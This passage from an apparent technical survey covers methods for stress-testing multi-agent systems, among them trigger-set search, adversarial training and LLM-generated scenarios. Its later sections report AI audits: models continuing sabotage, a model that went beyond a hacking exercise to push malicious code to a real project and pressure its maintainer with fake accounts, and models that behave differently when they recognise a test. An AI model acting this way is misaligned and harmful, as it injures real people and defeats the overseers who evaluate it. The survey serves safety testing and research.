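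For each pair, the method works backwards from collisions to calculate the probability of a crash from every state. A neural network then learns from runs of the full scene how much weight to give each pair in each situation, and adds its own estimate. In the full scene, 22.2% of the steered runs ended in a collision, compared with 0.11% under direct sampling. *Algorithms for black-box safety validation* (Corso, 2021) reports that combining solved parts this way works better than learning the full problem from scratch.

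To simplify the problem, the search lets only one of the four cars act at each step. Each car has seven options, including normal driving, so this reduces the number of combinations per step from 2,401 to 28. The search can still find crashes in which two cars drive abnormally one after the other, but not crashes that require both to do so at once.

Splitting the agents into small groups works best when most of the danger comes from interactions between pairs. The ACAS X coordination fault involves three aircraft, so it would not appear in any pairwise estimate. The neural network could learn it only if its training data included three-aircraft runs with the fault. In the relay network, any group that lacks one of the relays looks perfectly safe.

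### Training adversaries that cooperate

Engineers can also train several adversaries to cause a failure together. Wachi (2019), in *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained up to three adversaries against an agent following fixed rules. Each adversary also earned a reward for reaching its own goal safely, so that it would not simply ram the tested agent.

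In a simple environment with three adversaries, the tested agent failed in 99.2% of 1,000 episodes, while each adversary failed in less than 2%. When the adversaries trained without Wachi's methods for working out who contributed to a failure and without a better balance of training data, the tested agent failed in only 12.9% of episodes. Adding only the methods for assigning credit raised this to 82.9%, which accounts for most of the difference.

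Adversaries that train together learn to coordinate, which makes them better suited to testing deliberate attacks than accidents, because agents that make independent mistakes would rarely produce such well-timed combinations. The reward also doesn't depend on how likely a failure is.

### Starting small and adding agents

An engineer could instead search a small population first, then use the failures found there as starting points for searching a larger one. Early runs would need fewer model calls, and the engineer would begin each later stage with some idea of what goes wrong.

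But the small population may lack the agents that matter. Only about one in 1,150 random samples of 20 agents from the relay network contains all three relays. A small population may also be safer for other reasons. With a 10-metre error, the success rate of Yao and colleagues' search rose from 49% with five drones to 74% with 15, because larger swarms are denser and have less room to avoid obstacles. They searched each size separately, so their results don't show whether a failure from a small swarm is a good starting point for searching a large one.

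What agents could read affected cheating more than how many agents there were. When the agents had no earlier work to look at, Vaid found almost no cheating in teams of 7 (0 of 155 agents) or in teams of 256 (2 of 159).

### How large the searches have been

| Search | Agents | Population | What the search could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachi | Simulated particles and cars | 2 to 4 | The actions of up to three adversaries |
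| *Adaptive Stress Testing* | Aircraft | 2 or 3 | The pilots' own manoeuvres |
| *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation* | Cars | 2 or 5 | The other cars' speed, signals and turns |
| Yao and colleagues | Drones | 5 to 15 | One drone's GPS position |
| Li and colleagues | Agents trained by reward | 50 to 144 | Which agents turn hostile, and what they do |
| Li and colleagues | Agents with fixed flocking rules | 100 or 400 | Which agents turn hostile, and what they do |

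The largest population in any search in the table is 400 agents, which follow only simple flocking rules, though larger searches may exist elsewhere. None of the searches in the table involves language models.

Work on teams of language-model agents is on a much smaller scale. *FLARE* (2026) applies fuzzing, which feeds a program many altered inputs and keeps those that reach new behaviour. One of its examples is a video-making program with four agents. *SAFEFLOW* (2025) uses 25 hand-designed scenarios with two to five agents. In *MA-Mesh*, Lee, Kim and Woo (2026) randomly shut down agents and corrupted their prompts and outputs, without searching for the most damaging combination. Vaid tested far larger networks, but with a disturbance chosen in advance.

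### Replaying and copying runs

The computation required is one reason for the difference in scale. A drone mission takes about two minutes to simulate, and Yao and colleagues stopped after 20 runs for each choice of drones. Even 1,000 relay runs would take 4 million model calls.

Language models are also hard to replay. The tree search used on ACAS X relies on replaying seeds, which works only if the same inputs always produce the same run. Shah (2026) explains in *Causal Agent Replay* that models behind a provider's interface can give different replies even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. The provider processes many customers' requests together, and the batch size slightly alters the rounding. A local model with a fixed seed replayed exactly when it handled one request at a time. But at five seconds per call, a relay run on such a model would take more than five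 hours.

Storing the model's replies avoids some of this work. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) makes tests reproducible by recording what agents do and replacing the model with prepared replies. But if a message changes during a search, every agent that reads it needs a new model call, and so does every agent that reads what those agents write.

Caching can also make results look too certain, because if the same input always returns the same stored reply, repeated runs show none of the model's natural variation. Shah estimates how often a run fails when certain steps stay fixed, and recalculates these estimates each time because reusing them would remove the measured variation.

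Snapshots save the state of a run so that the search can return to it without replaying the beginning. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) notes that if going back means restarting every tool from saved files, an agent has to explore fewer alternatives or accept long delays. *DeltaBox* (2026) restores a saved state within milliseconds, can start many copies from it, and saves new states while the agent waits for the model's reply. *Planarian* (2026) also covers changes that an agent has made in remote services. In a population, all the agents' snapshots must also match. Otherwise one agent may remember sending a message that another has not yet received.

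A snapshot that looks complete can still omit information needed to reproduce a run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. They used a fixed sequence of actions instead of a language model. The restored run differed from the original for 9 of the 24 states when the tool failure rate was 5%, and for 20 states when it was 20%. The snapshots had left out the simulator's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once they saved that position too, every restored run matched the original.

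Two obvious checks, comparing copies of a snapshot with one another and comparing final grades, would have missed the error. The five copies of each snapshot always agreed because they all started from the same wrong position, and the final grades were the same in every case. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore recommend comparing restored runs with the original and reporting how often they agree.

For multilevel splitting, by contrast, the engineer should restore everything except the position in the random sequence, because otherwise all copies of a run will continue identically.

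### Deciding which agent's change mattered

Identifying which disturbances contributed to a failure speeds up learning during the search. Wachi reruns a failed simulation with one adversary at a time, then with pairs, using the same random seed. With three adversaries, this takes at most six extra runs. With 200 agents, there are 19,900 pairs, and the relay failure would not appear until the reruns reached the 1,313,400 groups of three.

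Reversing the acceptances in a failing run one at a time takes much less computation, because a typical failing relay run contains only about five. Reversing any one of the three relays' decisions prevents the failure. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise notes that reversing any one of several steps by different agents may prevent a failure, so the failure may have no single cause.

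Reversing one decision at a time fails to identify the responsible agents when a run has two sufficient causes. Suppose the three relays all accept, the scheduler and its backup also accept, and either group's acceptance is enough to cause the failure. Reversing any one decision then does not prevent the failure, so no agent appears to be responsible.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, handles both cases. It adds the decisions one at a time, records how much each one raises the chance of failure, and averages the results over all possible orders. If only the relays caused the failure, each would get about a third of the credit. Shah tested a version that samples only some of the orders, using an invented process that fails only if two steps both go wrong. It gave those steps 0.44 and 0.45 and an irrelevant third step almost nothing, so the sum was close to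 the correct total of 0.91. But the computation required grows quickly with the number of decisions. In the relay network, a single order of 200 decisions takes about 200 runs, or 800,000 model calls.

When the agents are language models, changing an early decision also gives every later agent a new chance to decide differently, so an irrelevant early step can seem important. Shah's simpler method therefore attributes the failure to the latest step at which a new decision still changes the outcome. In the relay network, that would be the relay in round 3, and the engineer would overlook the other two.

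Asking a language model to read the transcript takes far less computation, but Shah reports that the best such method on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, identified the responsible step only about 14% of the time. A transcript doesn't show what would have happened if one agent had acted differently.

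## Finding the smallest set of triggers that starts a cascade

Reversing decisions one at a time shows which faults were necessary for a known failure. Trigger-set search uses the same idea to find new failures. The engineer imposes a set of faults, runs the simulator, and narrows the set to the faults needed to start a cascade. A set that starts a cascade is a minimal trigger set if removing any one of its faults prevents the cascade.

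In the relay network, 19,306 of the roughly 2.5 billion sets of five agents cause a failure when all five accept the false notice, because each of those sets contains the three relays. The three relays are the only minimal trigger set, out of 1,313,400 possible triples. Finding them by testing triples in random order would take about 657,000 runs on average, or 2.6 billion model calls.

### Shrinking a set that fails

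Almost all small sets are harmless, so Random Chemistry starts from a large set that causes a failure and works down. Clarfeld and Eppstein (2019), in *Group-Testing on Hypergraphs with Variable-Cost Tests*, trace the idea to Stuart Kauffman, who imagined finding small groups of reacting molecules by testing random halves of a large mixture. The algorithm works like this:

1. Draw a large random set of faults, impose them all and run the simulator. Repeat with new sets until one causes a failure.
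2. Draw a random subset of about half the size from the failing set and test it.
3. If the subset also fails, continue from it. If not, draw another subset of the same failing set. After a fixed number of tries, often 20, give up and return to step 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until five or six faults remain.
5. Test every pair of the remaining faults, then every triple, and stop at the first one that fails. (Earlier tests must have ruled out single faults.)

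In the relay network, the engineer can start with all 200 agents accepting. Agents outside the tested set always reject, so a chance error cannot affect the result.

| Reduction | Chance that a random subset keeps all three relays | Average number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 200 to 100 agents | 12.3% | 8.1 |
| 100 to 50 | 12.1% | 8.3 |
| 50 to 25 | 11.7% | 8.5 |
| 25 to 12 | 9.6% | 10.5 |
| 12 to 6 | 9.1% | 11.0 |

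Shrinking the set therefore takes about 46 runs on average. Six agents form 15 pairs and 20 triples, so the final search takes at most 35 more. This brings the average total to at most about 81 runs, or 325,000 model calls. These averages assume no limit on tries. With a limit of 20 per size, about 42% of attempts would end early.

The coin-toss runs that identified the relays by comparing failures needed about as many calls, but the comparison worked only because every failure involved the same three agents. Random Chemistry can also handle unrelated trigger sets. If the network also fails whenever the scheduler and its backup both accept, about 70% of attempts will find that pair and 30% will find the relays, so ten attempts have a 97% chance of finding both. Importance sampling missed the scheduler pair when the engineer knew only about the relays.

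Clarfeld and Eppstein point out that Random Chemistry is a form of group testing, a field that began with a proposal to pool soldiers' blood samples and test each pool for syphilis. They used ideas from that field to design an alternative called SIGHT. SIGHT puts the faults in random order and uses binary search to find the fewest faults from the start of the list that cause a failure. The last of these must belong to a trigger set, so SIGHT keeps it, drops everything after it, and searches for the next member in the same way. In the relay network this takes at most 29 runs.

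On a model of the western US power grid, SIGHT needed fewer tests than Random Chemistry for each trigger set it found (a median of 56 against 68) but more time (149 seconds against 134). It took longer because it tests more sets that cause a blackout, and a blackout takes much longer to simulate than a grid that keeps working. A relay run takes 4,000 calls whether or not it fails, so SIGHT would be the better choice there, provided that each test is reliable.

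### Dangerous pairs in the Polish grid

In *Estimating Cascading Failure Risk with Random Chemistry*, Rezaei, Hines and Eppstein (2014) applied the method to a model of the Polish grid with 2,896 branches (lines and transformers). They counted a run as a failure if at least 5% of the load lost power. Starting from sets of 80 outages, they needed about 47 simulations for each trigger set found, including unsuccessful attempts. They estimated that 540 of the 4.2 million possible pairs of outages were dangerous, and a search of all pairs gave the same number.

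Trigger sets can also be used to calculate how often a system fails. If faults are independent and adding faults never prevents a failure, the probability that all the faults in a trigger set occur, whatever else goes wrong, is the product of their individual probabilities. For the relays, this product is the network's total failure probability, one in a million. Rezaei and colleagues multiply each product by the size of the resulting blackout and add up the results. This counts a run twice if it contains two trigger sets, but such runs contributed very little to the total.

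They found Random Chemistry more than 100 times faster than direct sampling. After a million simulations, direct sampling estimated the risk at 44.5 to 62.8 kW of expected lost load, and Random Chemistry estimated it at 50.1 to 50.4 kW. The second range was slightly too narrow because the estimated number of dangerous triples was still changing. After 20 million simulations, the Random Chemistry estimate was 50.5 kW.

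A few lines accounted for much of the risk. Halving the outage rates of the three most important lines reduced the risk by 33%. Rezaei and colleagues had no outage rates for individual Polish lines, so they assigned them at random around a realistic average. The exact percentage is therefore less meaningful than the finding that the risk was concentrated in a few lines.

Changing an outage rate does not change which sets are dangerous, so this calculation needed no new search. Clarfeld and colleagues used the same property to study correlated outages. An engineer testing agents could find trigger sets before choosing a disturbance model, then compare the risk under several models. But the list of trigger sets does depend on the system's state. On a smaller test grid, the risk of very large blackouts was highest at about 70% of the normal load, so a list made for a busy agent network may not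 apply to a quiet one.

### Estimating how many trigger sets remain

A search that keeps finding the same trigger sets has probably found most of them. Rezaei and colleagues compare this to drawing numbered balls from a jar and putting each one back. If the jar holds N balls and every ball is equally likely, the expected number of different balls after i draws is

N × (1 − (1 − 1/N)ⁱ).

If 1,000 successful searches return 455 different trigger sets, the formula gives N ≈ 540, so about 85 remain.

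But some trigger sets are easier to find than others. Suppose there are 540, and half of them are ten times as likely to be found as the rest. After 1,000 finds, the engineer will have found about 338 different sets, and the formula will give 22 as the number still to be found, when the true number is 202.

Rezaei and colleagues therefore fitted a more flexible curve. In three runs, its estimate converged to the correct number of dangerous pairs. For triples, it estimated a total of about 64,000, of which they had found 38,212. They could not check that estimate exhaustively because there are four billion possible triples. In the western US model, Clarfeld and Eppstein measured the unevenness directly. The most common line belonged to 30.3% of all dangerous pairs but only 20.4% of the pairs that Random Chemistry found. For that grid, Clarfeld and colleagues could only put bounds on the number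 of dangerous triples.

Even a good estimate covers only the kinds of fault included in the search, so it may leave out a faulty update shared by all the relays.

### When an extra fault prevents the failure

Random Chemistry assumes that any set of outages that contains a trigger set will also start a cascade. Rezaei and colleagues tested this by adding each possible third outage to each dangerous pair. Most blackouts stayed within about 2% of their original size, and the assumption raised the total risk estimate by only 0.6%.

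In some grids, additional failures can reduce the loss of supply. Soltan, Mazauric and Zussman (2014), in *Cascading Failures in Power Grids*, constructed a grid in which a single line failure cuts off all supply, but a larger set of failures that includes the same line cuts off none, because the additional failures change how power flows through the remaining lines.

Agent populations can break the assumption in more ways. Suppose a monitor halts the relay network whenever more than ten agents accept the false notice. The three relays can still cause a failure by themselves, but any set of 100 or 200 agents would trip the monitor, so Random Chemistry has no failing set to shrink. The engineer would have to start with sets of ten, and only about one in 11,000 of those contains all three relays, so the search would take 44 million model calls instead of 325,000. The package-service overload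 that led OpenAI to investigate before the Hugging Face attack was a similar alarm. An extra fault can also stop a cascade directly, for example by crashing the agent that would have passed the false message on.

Trying starting sets of several sizes therefore makes sense. Clarfeld and Eppstein found that small starting sets can also save time. On the western US grid, starting from 96 outages instead of 320 nearly doubled the speed of the search, although 97% of the starting sets caused no blackout.

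### Choosing the most influential agents

Marketing researchers have studied how a company should choose k people to receive free samples so that their recommendations reach as many others as possible. The similar problem in an agent network is choosing which k agents to mislead. Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2015) analyse a greedy method in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network*. The method repeatedly adds the person who increases the expected spread the most, and in several standard models it achieves at least about 63% of the best possible spread.

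The guarantee depends on diminishing returns, known as submodularity. If f(S) is the expected spread from a starting set S, and T contains everything in S and possibly more, then adding a person v must satisfy

f(S ∪ {v}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {v}) − f(T).

This holds if each newly convinced person has one independent chance to convince each neighbour. It also holds if people act once enough of their neighbours have, as long as each person's threshold is random in a suitable way. Averaging over the possible thresholds smooths out sudden jumps.

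The relay network has a fixed threshold. The first two relays each add one agent to the number acting on the notice, and the third adds at least 99. For its first two choices, the greedy method measures the same gain from a relay as from an ordinary agent, so it picks at random. After 597 runs it will have chosen three agents, with a chance of about one in 6,600 that they are the relays. Otherwise, three agents act on the notice instead of at least 101, which is less than 3% of the best result. If the method kept adding agents, it would need about 100 on average before its set included two relays and it could measure the larger gain from the third.

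Random Chemistry avoids this because removing any relay from a failing set has an obvious effect, but it isn't guaranteed to find the worst trigger set. Soltan and colleagues proved that finding the k line failures that cut off the most supply is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can solve every large case in a reasonable time.

### One seeded error in a small team

A single fault can start a cascade in real teams of language-model agents. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six software frameworks for running such teams in *From Spark to Fire*. They gave the first agent to act a system prompt containing a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source. The error reached every agent in every run in five frameworks, and 89% of agents on average in the sixth, LangChain. The reviewers included in some teams did not reliably stop it.

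In the two frameworks with a central coordinator, an error that Xie and colleagues planted in the coordinator reached every agent. When they planted it in a worker instead, it reached an average of only 10% of agents in one framework and 16% in the other. Each team had four agents, so the worker alone would make up 25%. In many runs, then, even that worker can't have acted on the notice.

These teams had only three or four agents, and a larger network may need more seeds. Planting the error in a system prompt also nearly forces the agent to accept it. When Xie and colleagues sent a plain false claim as an ordinary message, it rarely affected the final result in most settings, but in one setting it did so in 47% of runs. The experiment with planted notices is therefore good evidence of how an error spreads once an agent has adopted it, but weak evidence of how often agents adopt it.

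Xie and colleagues also fitted a model in which every agent that holds the error has an independent chance of passing it to each neighbour in each round. The greedy method would work well in this model because the model has diminishing returns, but the model cannot represent a failure that needs three particular agents. The main fit used teams of five agents passing on a meaningless code word, which is a poor test of whether agents believe a claim only after several others have repeated it.

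### Networks that are both reliable and resistant

More connections let an agent check its answers against those of more agents, but also give errors more routes through the network. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) calculates when a network can have enough connections to be reliable without letting errors spread.

The reliability calculation assumes that each agent takes a majority vote over its own answer and those of its neighbours. If each answer is independently right 65% of the time, an agent needs at least 16 neighbours to be right 90% of the time.

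For spread, they calculate a reproduction number, R, much like the R₀ that Wu and colleagues use. If every agent has k neighbours,

R = q × τ × k,

where q is the chance that an exposed agent adopts the error and τ is the average exposure along each connection. Keeping R below 1 requires k to be less than 1/(qτ). In their example with 32 agents and τ = 0.12, the result depends on how easily agents adopt errors:

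| Chance of adopting the error | Neighbours needed for reliability | Neighbours allowed by the limit on spread | Workable range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | At least 16 | Fewer than 50 | 16 to 31 |
| 1/3 | At least 16 | Fewer than 25 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | At least 16 | Fewer than 12.5 | None |

The conflict disappears if each agent has a fixed messaging budget that it divides among its neighbours. Adding neighbours then weakens each connection, and R stays the same.

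The two halves of this analysis treat messages differently. One false message would seldom change the answer of an agent that takes a majority vote over 17 answers, yet in the model of spread a single neighbour is enough to convince it. If agents really voted, a cascade would usually need several faults at once, and R would give little information about which ones. Agents that share a model also tend to make the same mistakes, so 16 neighbours might not be enough for 90% accuracy.

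Niu and colleagues also tested six copies of the model grok-4.3. As the number of exposed neighbours rose from two to four and then five, the average number who adopted a planted error rose from 0.67 to 1.33 and then 1.67, so the share stayed at one third. However, the agents saw reliability scores for their own source and for the false report, and they followed the higher score in all 420 decisions. The scores therefore fixed that share in advance, and the test does not measure how easily agents believe one another in ordinary work.

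### Trigger sets that work only sometimes

Unlike in the cases so far, the same faults may cause a failure in one run with language-model agents and not in the next. Niu and colleagues simulated this with 32 agents, counting an outbreak whenever at least seven of them adopted the error. The last column below shows how many runs would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one outbreak. If c is the chance of an outbreak in one run, that number is ln 0.05 / ln(1 − c), rounded up.

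| R | Runs with an outbreak | Repeats needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 4.6% | 64 |
| 1.20 | 19.6% | 14 |
| 1.28 | 26.6% | 10 |
| 2.40 | 58.4% | 4 |

Outbreaks still occurred when R was below 1, and more than 40% of runs had no outbreak when R was 2.4. The definition of a trigger set therefore needs a minimum failure rate, such as failure in at least half of runs. Without a minimum, if the other agents in the relay network could still make their own mistakes, two relays would count as a trigger set because the third accepts by chance 1% of the time.

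Random Chemistry handles missed failures fairly well while shrinking a set, because it draws another subset after a miss. If the three relays cause a failure only half the time, testing each subset once takes about 93 runs on average to get down to six agents. Testing each subset up to five times would take more than 200, since about seven out of eight subsets lack at least one of the relays and repeating those tests is a waste. The engineer needs to raise the limit on tries, though, because with 20 per size, only about one attempt in seven would get down to six agents.

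The final search does need repeats, because the engineer has to conclude that the smaller sets are safe. Running each of the 35 pairs and triples five times takes up to 175 runs and still leaves a 3% chance of missing a set that causes a failure half the time. SIGHT is more sensitive to missed failures, because each result determines which part of the list it searches next.

To calculate risk, the engineer also has to multiply the probability of each trigger set by its chance of causing a failure. Estimating that chance to within 10% of its true value takes about 100 runs if the chance is 50%, and about 1,900 if it is 5%.

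## Using language models to write stress scenarios

Random Chemistry finds trigger sets only among the faults that an engineer has listed. The other searches have the same limit, because someone has to name the inputs or write the disturbance model beforehand. A language model can propose disturbances that nobody has listed or modelled. For the relay network, it might suggest a contract with a misleading cancellation clause, a rumour that the warehouse is closing, or two managers who give contradictory instructions.

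Using language models to write stress scenarios works better for agents that exchange text than for cars. A driving simulator can stage a burst water main only if someone has programmed one, but any network of these agents can receive a rumour, because a rumour is only a message.

### From a draft to a run

Most systems of this kind use some version of the same loop:

1. The language model drafts a scenario from a description of the system under test.
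2. A program checks the draft against a schema, which sets out the required fields and permitted values, and repairs or rejects drafts that break it.
3. The simulator runs the scenario.
4. A score records how close the run came to the failure event.
5. The language model receives the score and the log, then revises the scenario or drafts a new one.

Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang (2026), in *AutonomyLens*, describe an early design of such a loop for drones. In their example, a search-and-rescue drone loses sight of a missing person near dense trees, just as gusts hit and the satellite positioning signal weakens. The next drafts of the scenario might strengthen the gusts or weaken the signal earlier. Comparing these runs would help separate the causes. Agrawal and colleagues want developers to review every draft and explanation, because a language model may give a confident account of a failure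 that had several causes.

### Keeping invalid scenarios out

*PlannerForge* (Gao, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tests motion planners, the software that chooses an automated car's path. An engineer might ask for a junction in Munich with light traffic and a turning truck. The language model only translates this request into settings, such as the place and the mix of vehicles. Ordinary software then fetches the real road map and simulates the traffic. Of 200 requests, 193 produced a scenario that ran, compared with 144 for an earlier tool that follows fixed rules. The planner crashed in 20.0% of PlannerForge's scenarios and 6.1% of the earlier tool's.

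The higher crash rate is weaker evidence than it looks. The other vehicles follow fixed paths and do not react to the tested car, so real drivers might have prevented some of these crashes.

When Gao and colleagues edited existing scenarios, leaving the physics to a simulator made many more of the edits physically possible. In an earlier tool, the language model wrote the vehicles' coordinates itself, and only 31% of its edits were possible. With PlannerForge, which uses a simulator for the physics, at least 94% were possible for every type of edit.

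A scenario can also pass every automatic check and still be wrong. In *Using Large Language Models for Black-Box Testing of FMU-Based Simulations*, Mughees, Sudheerbabu and colleagues (2026) tested a sealed simulation of a ship engine's oil cooling system. GPT-4.1 first wrote goals in words, for example that the oil should return to its set temperature after a sudden rise in engine load. It then wrote plans with numbers and expected results. In six rounds without human review, only 25 of 54 scenarios were valid. Some of the others listed expected results that a correct system would not produce, which could lead to false reports of faults.

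Nearly all the scenarios were valid after an expert had reviewed the goals and plans. Mughees and colleagues planted 70 errors in the simulator's output. Six of the scenarios detected 47 of them, and a set that an expert wrote by hand detected 48. Using the language model saved some writing, but its scenarios did not catch more errors. Review would matter even more in the relay network, where each invalid scenario wastes 4,000 model calls.

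### Scenarios from crash records

Parashar and Fan (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, started from US reports of crashes involving automated vehicles. Of the 1,911 reports with a readable description, they kept the 235 with movements that their simulator could easily reproduce (driving straight, turning left and turning right). They sorted these into 20 groups, and GPT-5.2 wrote one scenario for each group.

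Seventeen of the 20 scenarios matched their group's road type, vehicle movements and roadworks. Four of the 20 ended in a collision at the first attempt. All four included roadworks, which the language model had added by mistake in one case. The tested driving software reacted less to traffic cones than to cars and often hit the cones. In 14 of the other 16 scenarios, one round of revision reduced the smallest gap between the vehicles.

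The real records led to the discovery of a genuine weakness within 20 scenarios. But the simulator's limits had already excluded 88% of the readable reports, including any unusual accidents that a fixed list of movements could not describe.

### Dividing effort between new topics and known weak spots

Revising a promising scenario leaves fewer runs for trying new ones. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses tree search to divide runs between the two. The system tests one language model at a time on questions with checkable answers, and each node in the tree is a question that has already been tested.

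The search first chooses between two branches. In the "Macro" branch, the generator receives typical questions from the topics covered so far and writes a new question on a different topic. In the "Micro" branch, it changes a detail of an earlier question, such as a name. At each fork, the search uses the same selection rule as the tree search in adaptive stress testing, but replaces the average reward with the share of follow-up questions that the tested model got wrong.

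Huang and colleagues tested 12 models with 100 questions based on each of five benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B got 71% to 90% of the questions wrong, compared with 35% to 67% for questions from two earlier methods. Its failures formed 19 groups, while its errors on the existing benchmarks formed four. However, 37% of the failures didn't fit any group.

Human reviewers judged about 94% of the reference answers correct. The remaining 6% matter most for strong models. GPT-5.2 got 29% of questions wrong in one test, so a 6% rate of faulty reference answers could account for about a fifth of its apparent failures.

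For a population of agents, the Macro branch could look for new kinds of disturbance while the Micro branch varied those that had nearly caused a failure. Five hundred relay runs would take 2 million model calls, which is affordable. But the search is guided by the share of outright failures, which would probably stay at zero throughout, so it would need a progress score instead.

### Whole populations and behavioural audits

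*LLM-empowered Agents Simulation Framework for Scenario Generation in Service Ecosystem Governance* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2025) uses three language-model agents to write scenarios for a market of people, companies and software services that depend on one another. The first agent writes the conditions, including extremes such as a surge in demand. The second builds the network of relationships, and the third plans the tasks and adjusts the experiment. The scenarios are meant to let managers rehearse decisions, not to find failures among language-model agents.

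The measure of the market's health could still be useful for a stress test. This measure depends on how participants are spread across niches. With 200 participants, it is highest when they are spread evenly over about 14 niches, and it falls if they crowd into one. It could reveal problems that nobody had defined as failures, but it would miss a false notice that spread without causing anyone to change niches.

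AI laboratories and government testers use written scenarios mainly to audit individual models. In an automated behavioural audit, one language model simulates the tested model's user and workplace, and another checks the transcript for misconduct. The UK AI Security Institute tested whether three Anthropic models would sabotage research and found no instances of it. It cautioned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success. It said a key next step was to search for scenarios that are optimised to produce failures but remain realistic.

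In a later round, AISI also tested whether models would continue sabotage already under way. Claude Mythos Preview continued it in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. These tests, like the unsafe work histories of Wu and colleagues, start after the first fault, so they do not measure how often a model would begin sabotage on its own.

### Familiar stories and shared blind spots

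Generated scenarios tend to resemble one another. In at least three of Parashar and Fan's 20 accounts, the other car speeds up and then brakes abruptly, once at a left turn, once at a crossing and once on a roundabout. This was one of only two irregular behaviours the simulator offered, and the prompt could include them. Mughees and colleagues removed duplicates automatically, but their program detected only exact matches, so it would keep reworded versions of the same scenario.

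A language model asked to write stress scenarios for agent networks may well keep proposing familiar ones, such as forged emails and malicious insiders. The Hugging Face attack grew out of a much less familiar combination of impossible tasks and a shared package cache.

A generator may also share blind spots with the agents. If both run on the same model, the generator may never propose the messages that the agents accept too readily, because it too tends to treat them as ordinary.

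One remedy is to reward variety. Huang and colleagues define the value of a set of failures as

U = Σ min(n_k, m),

where n_k is the number of failures of kind k, and m is the most that can count for any one kind. If m is 5, a hundred failures of one kind are worth 5, while 20 failures spread evenly over ten kinds are worth 20. ProbeLLM uses this as a guide and does not optimise it directly. The result also depends on how the engineer defines a kind. Grouping by topic would count one mistake about deliveries and the same mistake about invoices as two kinds, so ProbeLLM groups failures by a description of the error as well as the question.

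Another approach is to choose in advance which properties of the scenarios will vary. *AgentDrive* (Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah, 2026) generated 300,000 driving scenarios from combinations of seven properties, such as road layout and driver behaviour. This produces a wide range of scenarios, but it again relies on a fixed list, which using a language model was supposed to make unnecessary.

Using several generators may help with shared blind spots. Huang and colleagues repeated part of their study with two other models writing the questions:

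| Tested model | Wrong answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 as generator | Wrong answers, Llama 3.3 70B as generator | Groups of failures (Claude, Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41% | 56% | 9, 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 56% | 6, 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 32% | 46% | 10, 10 |
| Ministral-8B | 55% | 61% | 13, 14 |

The choice of generator matters, but the generator whose questions produce a higher error rate is not necessarily better. Llama may have found weaknesses that Claude missed, or it may have written more questions with wrong reference answers. A useful comparison would check each generator's questions separately and count the valid kinds of failure that only one generator found.

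Human reviewers are good at removing bad scenarios but are less likely to notice missing ones. Records of real incidents can supply some of the missing scenarios.

### Estimating likelihood afterwards

A language model does not write scenarios in proportion to how often they occur, so the share that fail is again not the real failure rate. Roadworks appeared in four of Parashar and Fan's 20 scenarios but in nine of the 235 crashes, partly because writing one scenario per group gives rare groups extra weight. The nine in 235 counts only crashes, so it doesn't show how often cars drive past roadworks safely.

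An engineer can estimate a scenario's contribution to the failure rate after finding it. Suppose a forged notice from the warehouse reaches the relay network in one run in 10,000, and the network fails in 30% of those runs. That scenario adds three failures per 100,000 runs. Repeated simulation can estimate the 30%, but the one in 10,000 has to come from logs or from a guess like those in any other disturbance model. The sum of these contributions omits failures caused by disturbances that nobody proposed.

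Zhou and colleagues discard scenarios with a low credibility score before they assess risk. This is a sensible filter, but a language model's plausibility score does not measure how often a scenario would occur. A detailed story can also seem more credible than a vague one, although each added detail makes it less probable.

### Agents that recognise a test

In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, as AISI (2026) describes, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer.

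AISI then replayed the situation in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar behaviour.

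Newer Claude models attacked less, but AISI reports that they more often wrote that they were being tested. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models recognizing the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Suppose a model attacks in 20% of runs when it takes the situation for real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20% of tests, its measured attack rate is 16%. A successor that behaves the same way but recognises 80% of tests would have a measured rate of 4%, despite being just as dangerous in real use. Excluding runs in which the model mentions a test only partly fixes this, because a model may recognise a test without saying so.

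A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual because it thinks its conduct is being judged, but it may also behave worse because it thinks nobody real is involved. In the original incident the people were real, and the model's belief that they were simulated was part of what went wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation. Good behaviour in an artificial scenario is weaker evidence, especially if the model has said that it is being tested.

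Recognition that a scenario is artificial could be a worse problem in a population. If each of 200 agents has a 1% chance of noticing, at least one will notice in 87% of runs. If that agent tells the others, most runs no longer show how the population would normally behave, even though testing the agents one at a time would suggest that recognition is rare.

### Leaving the numbers to a search

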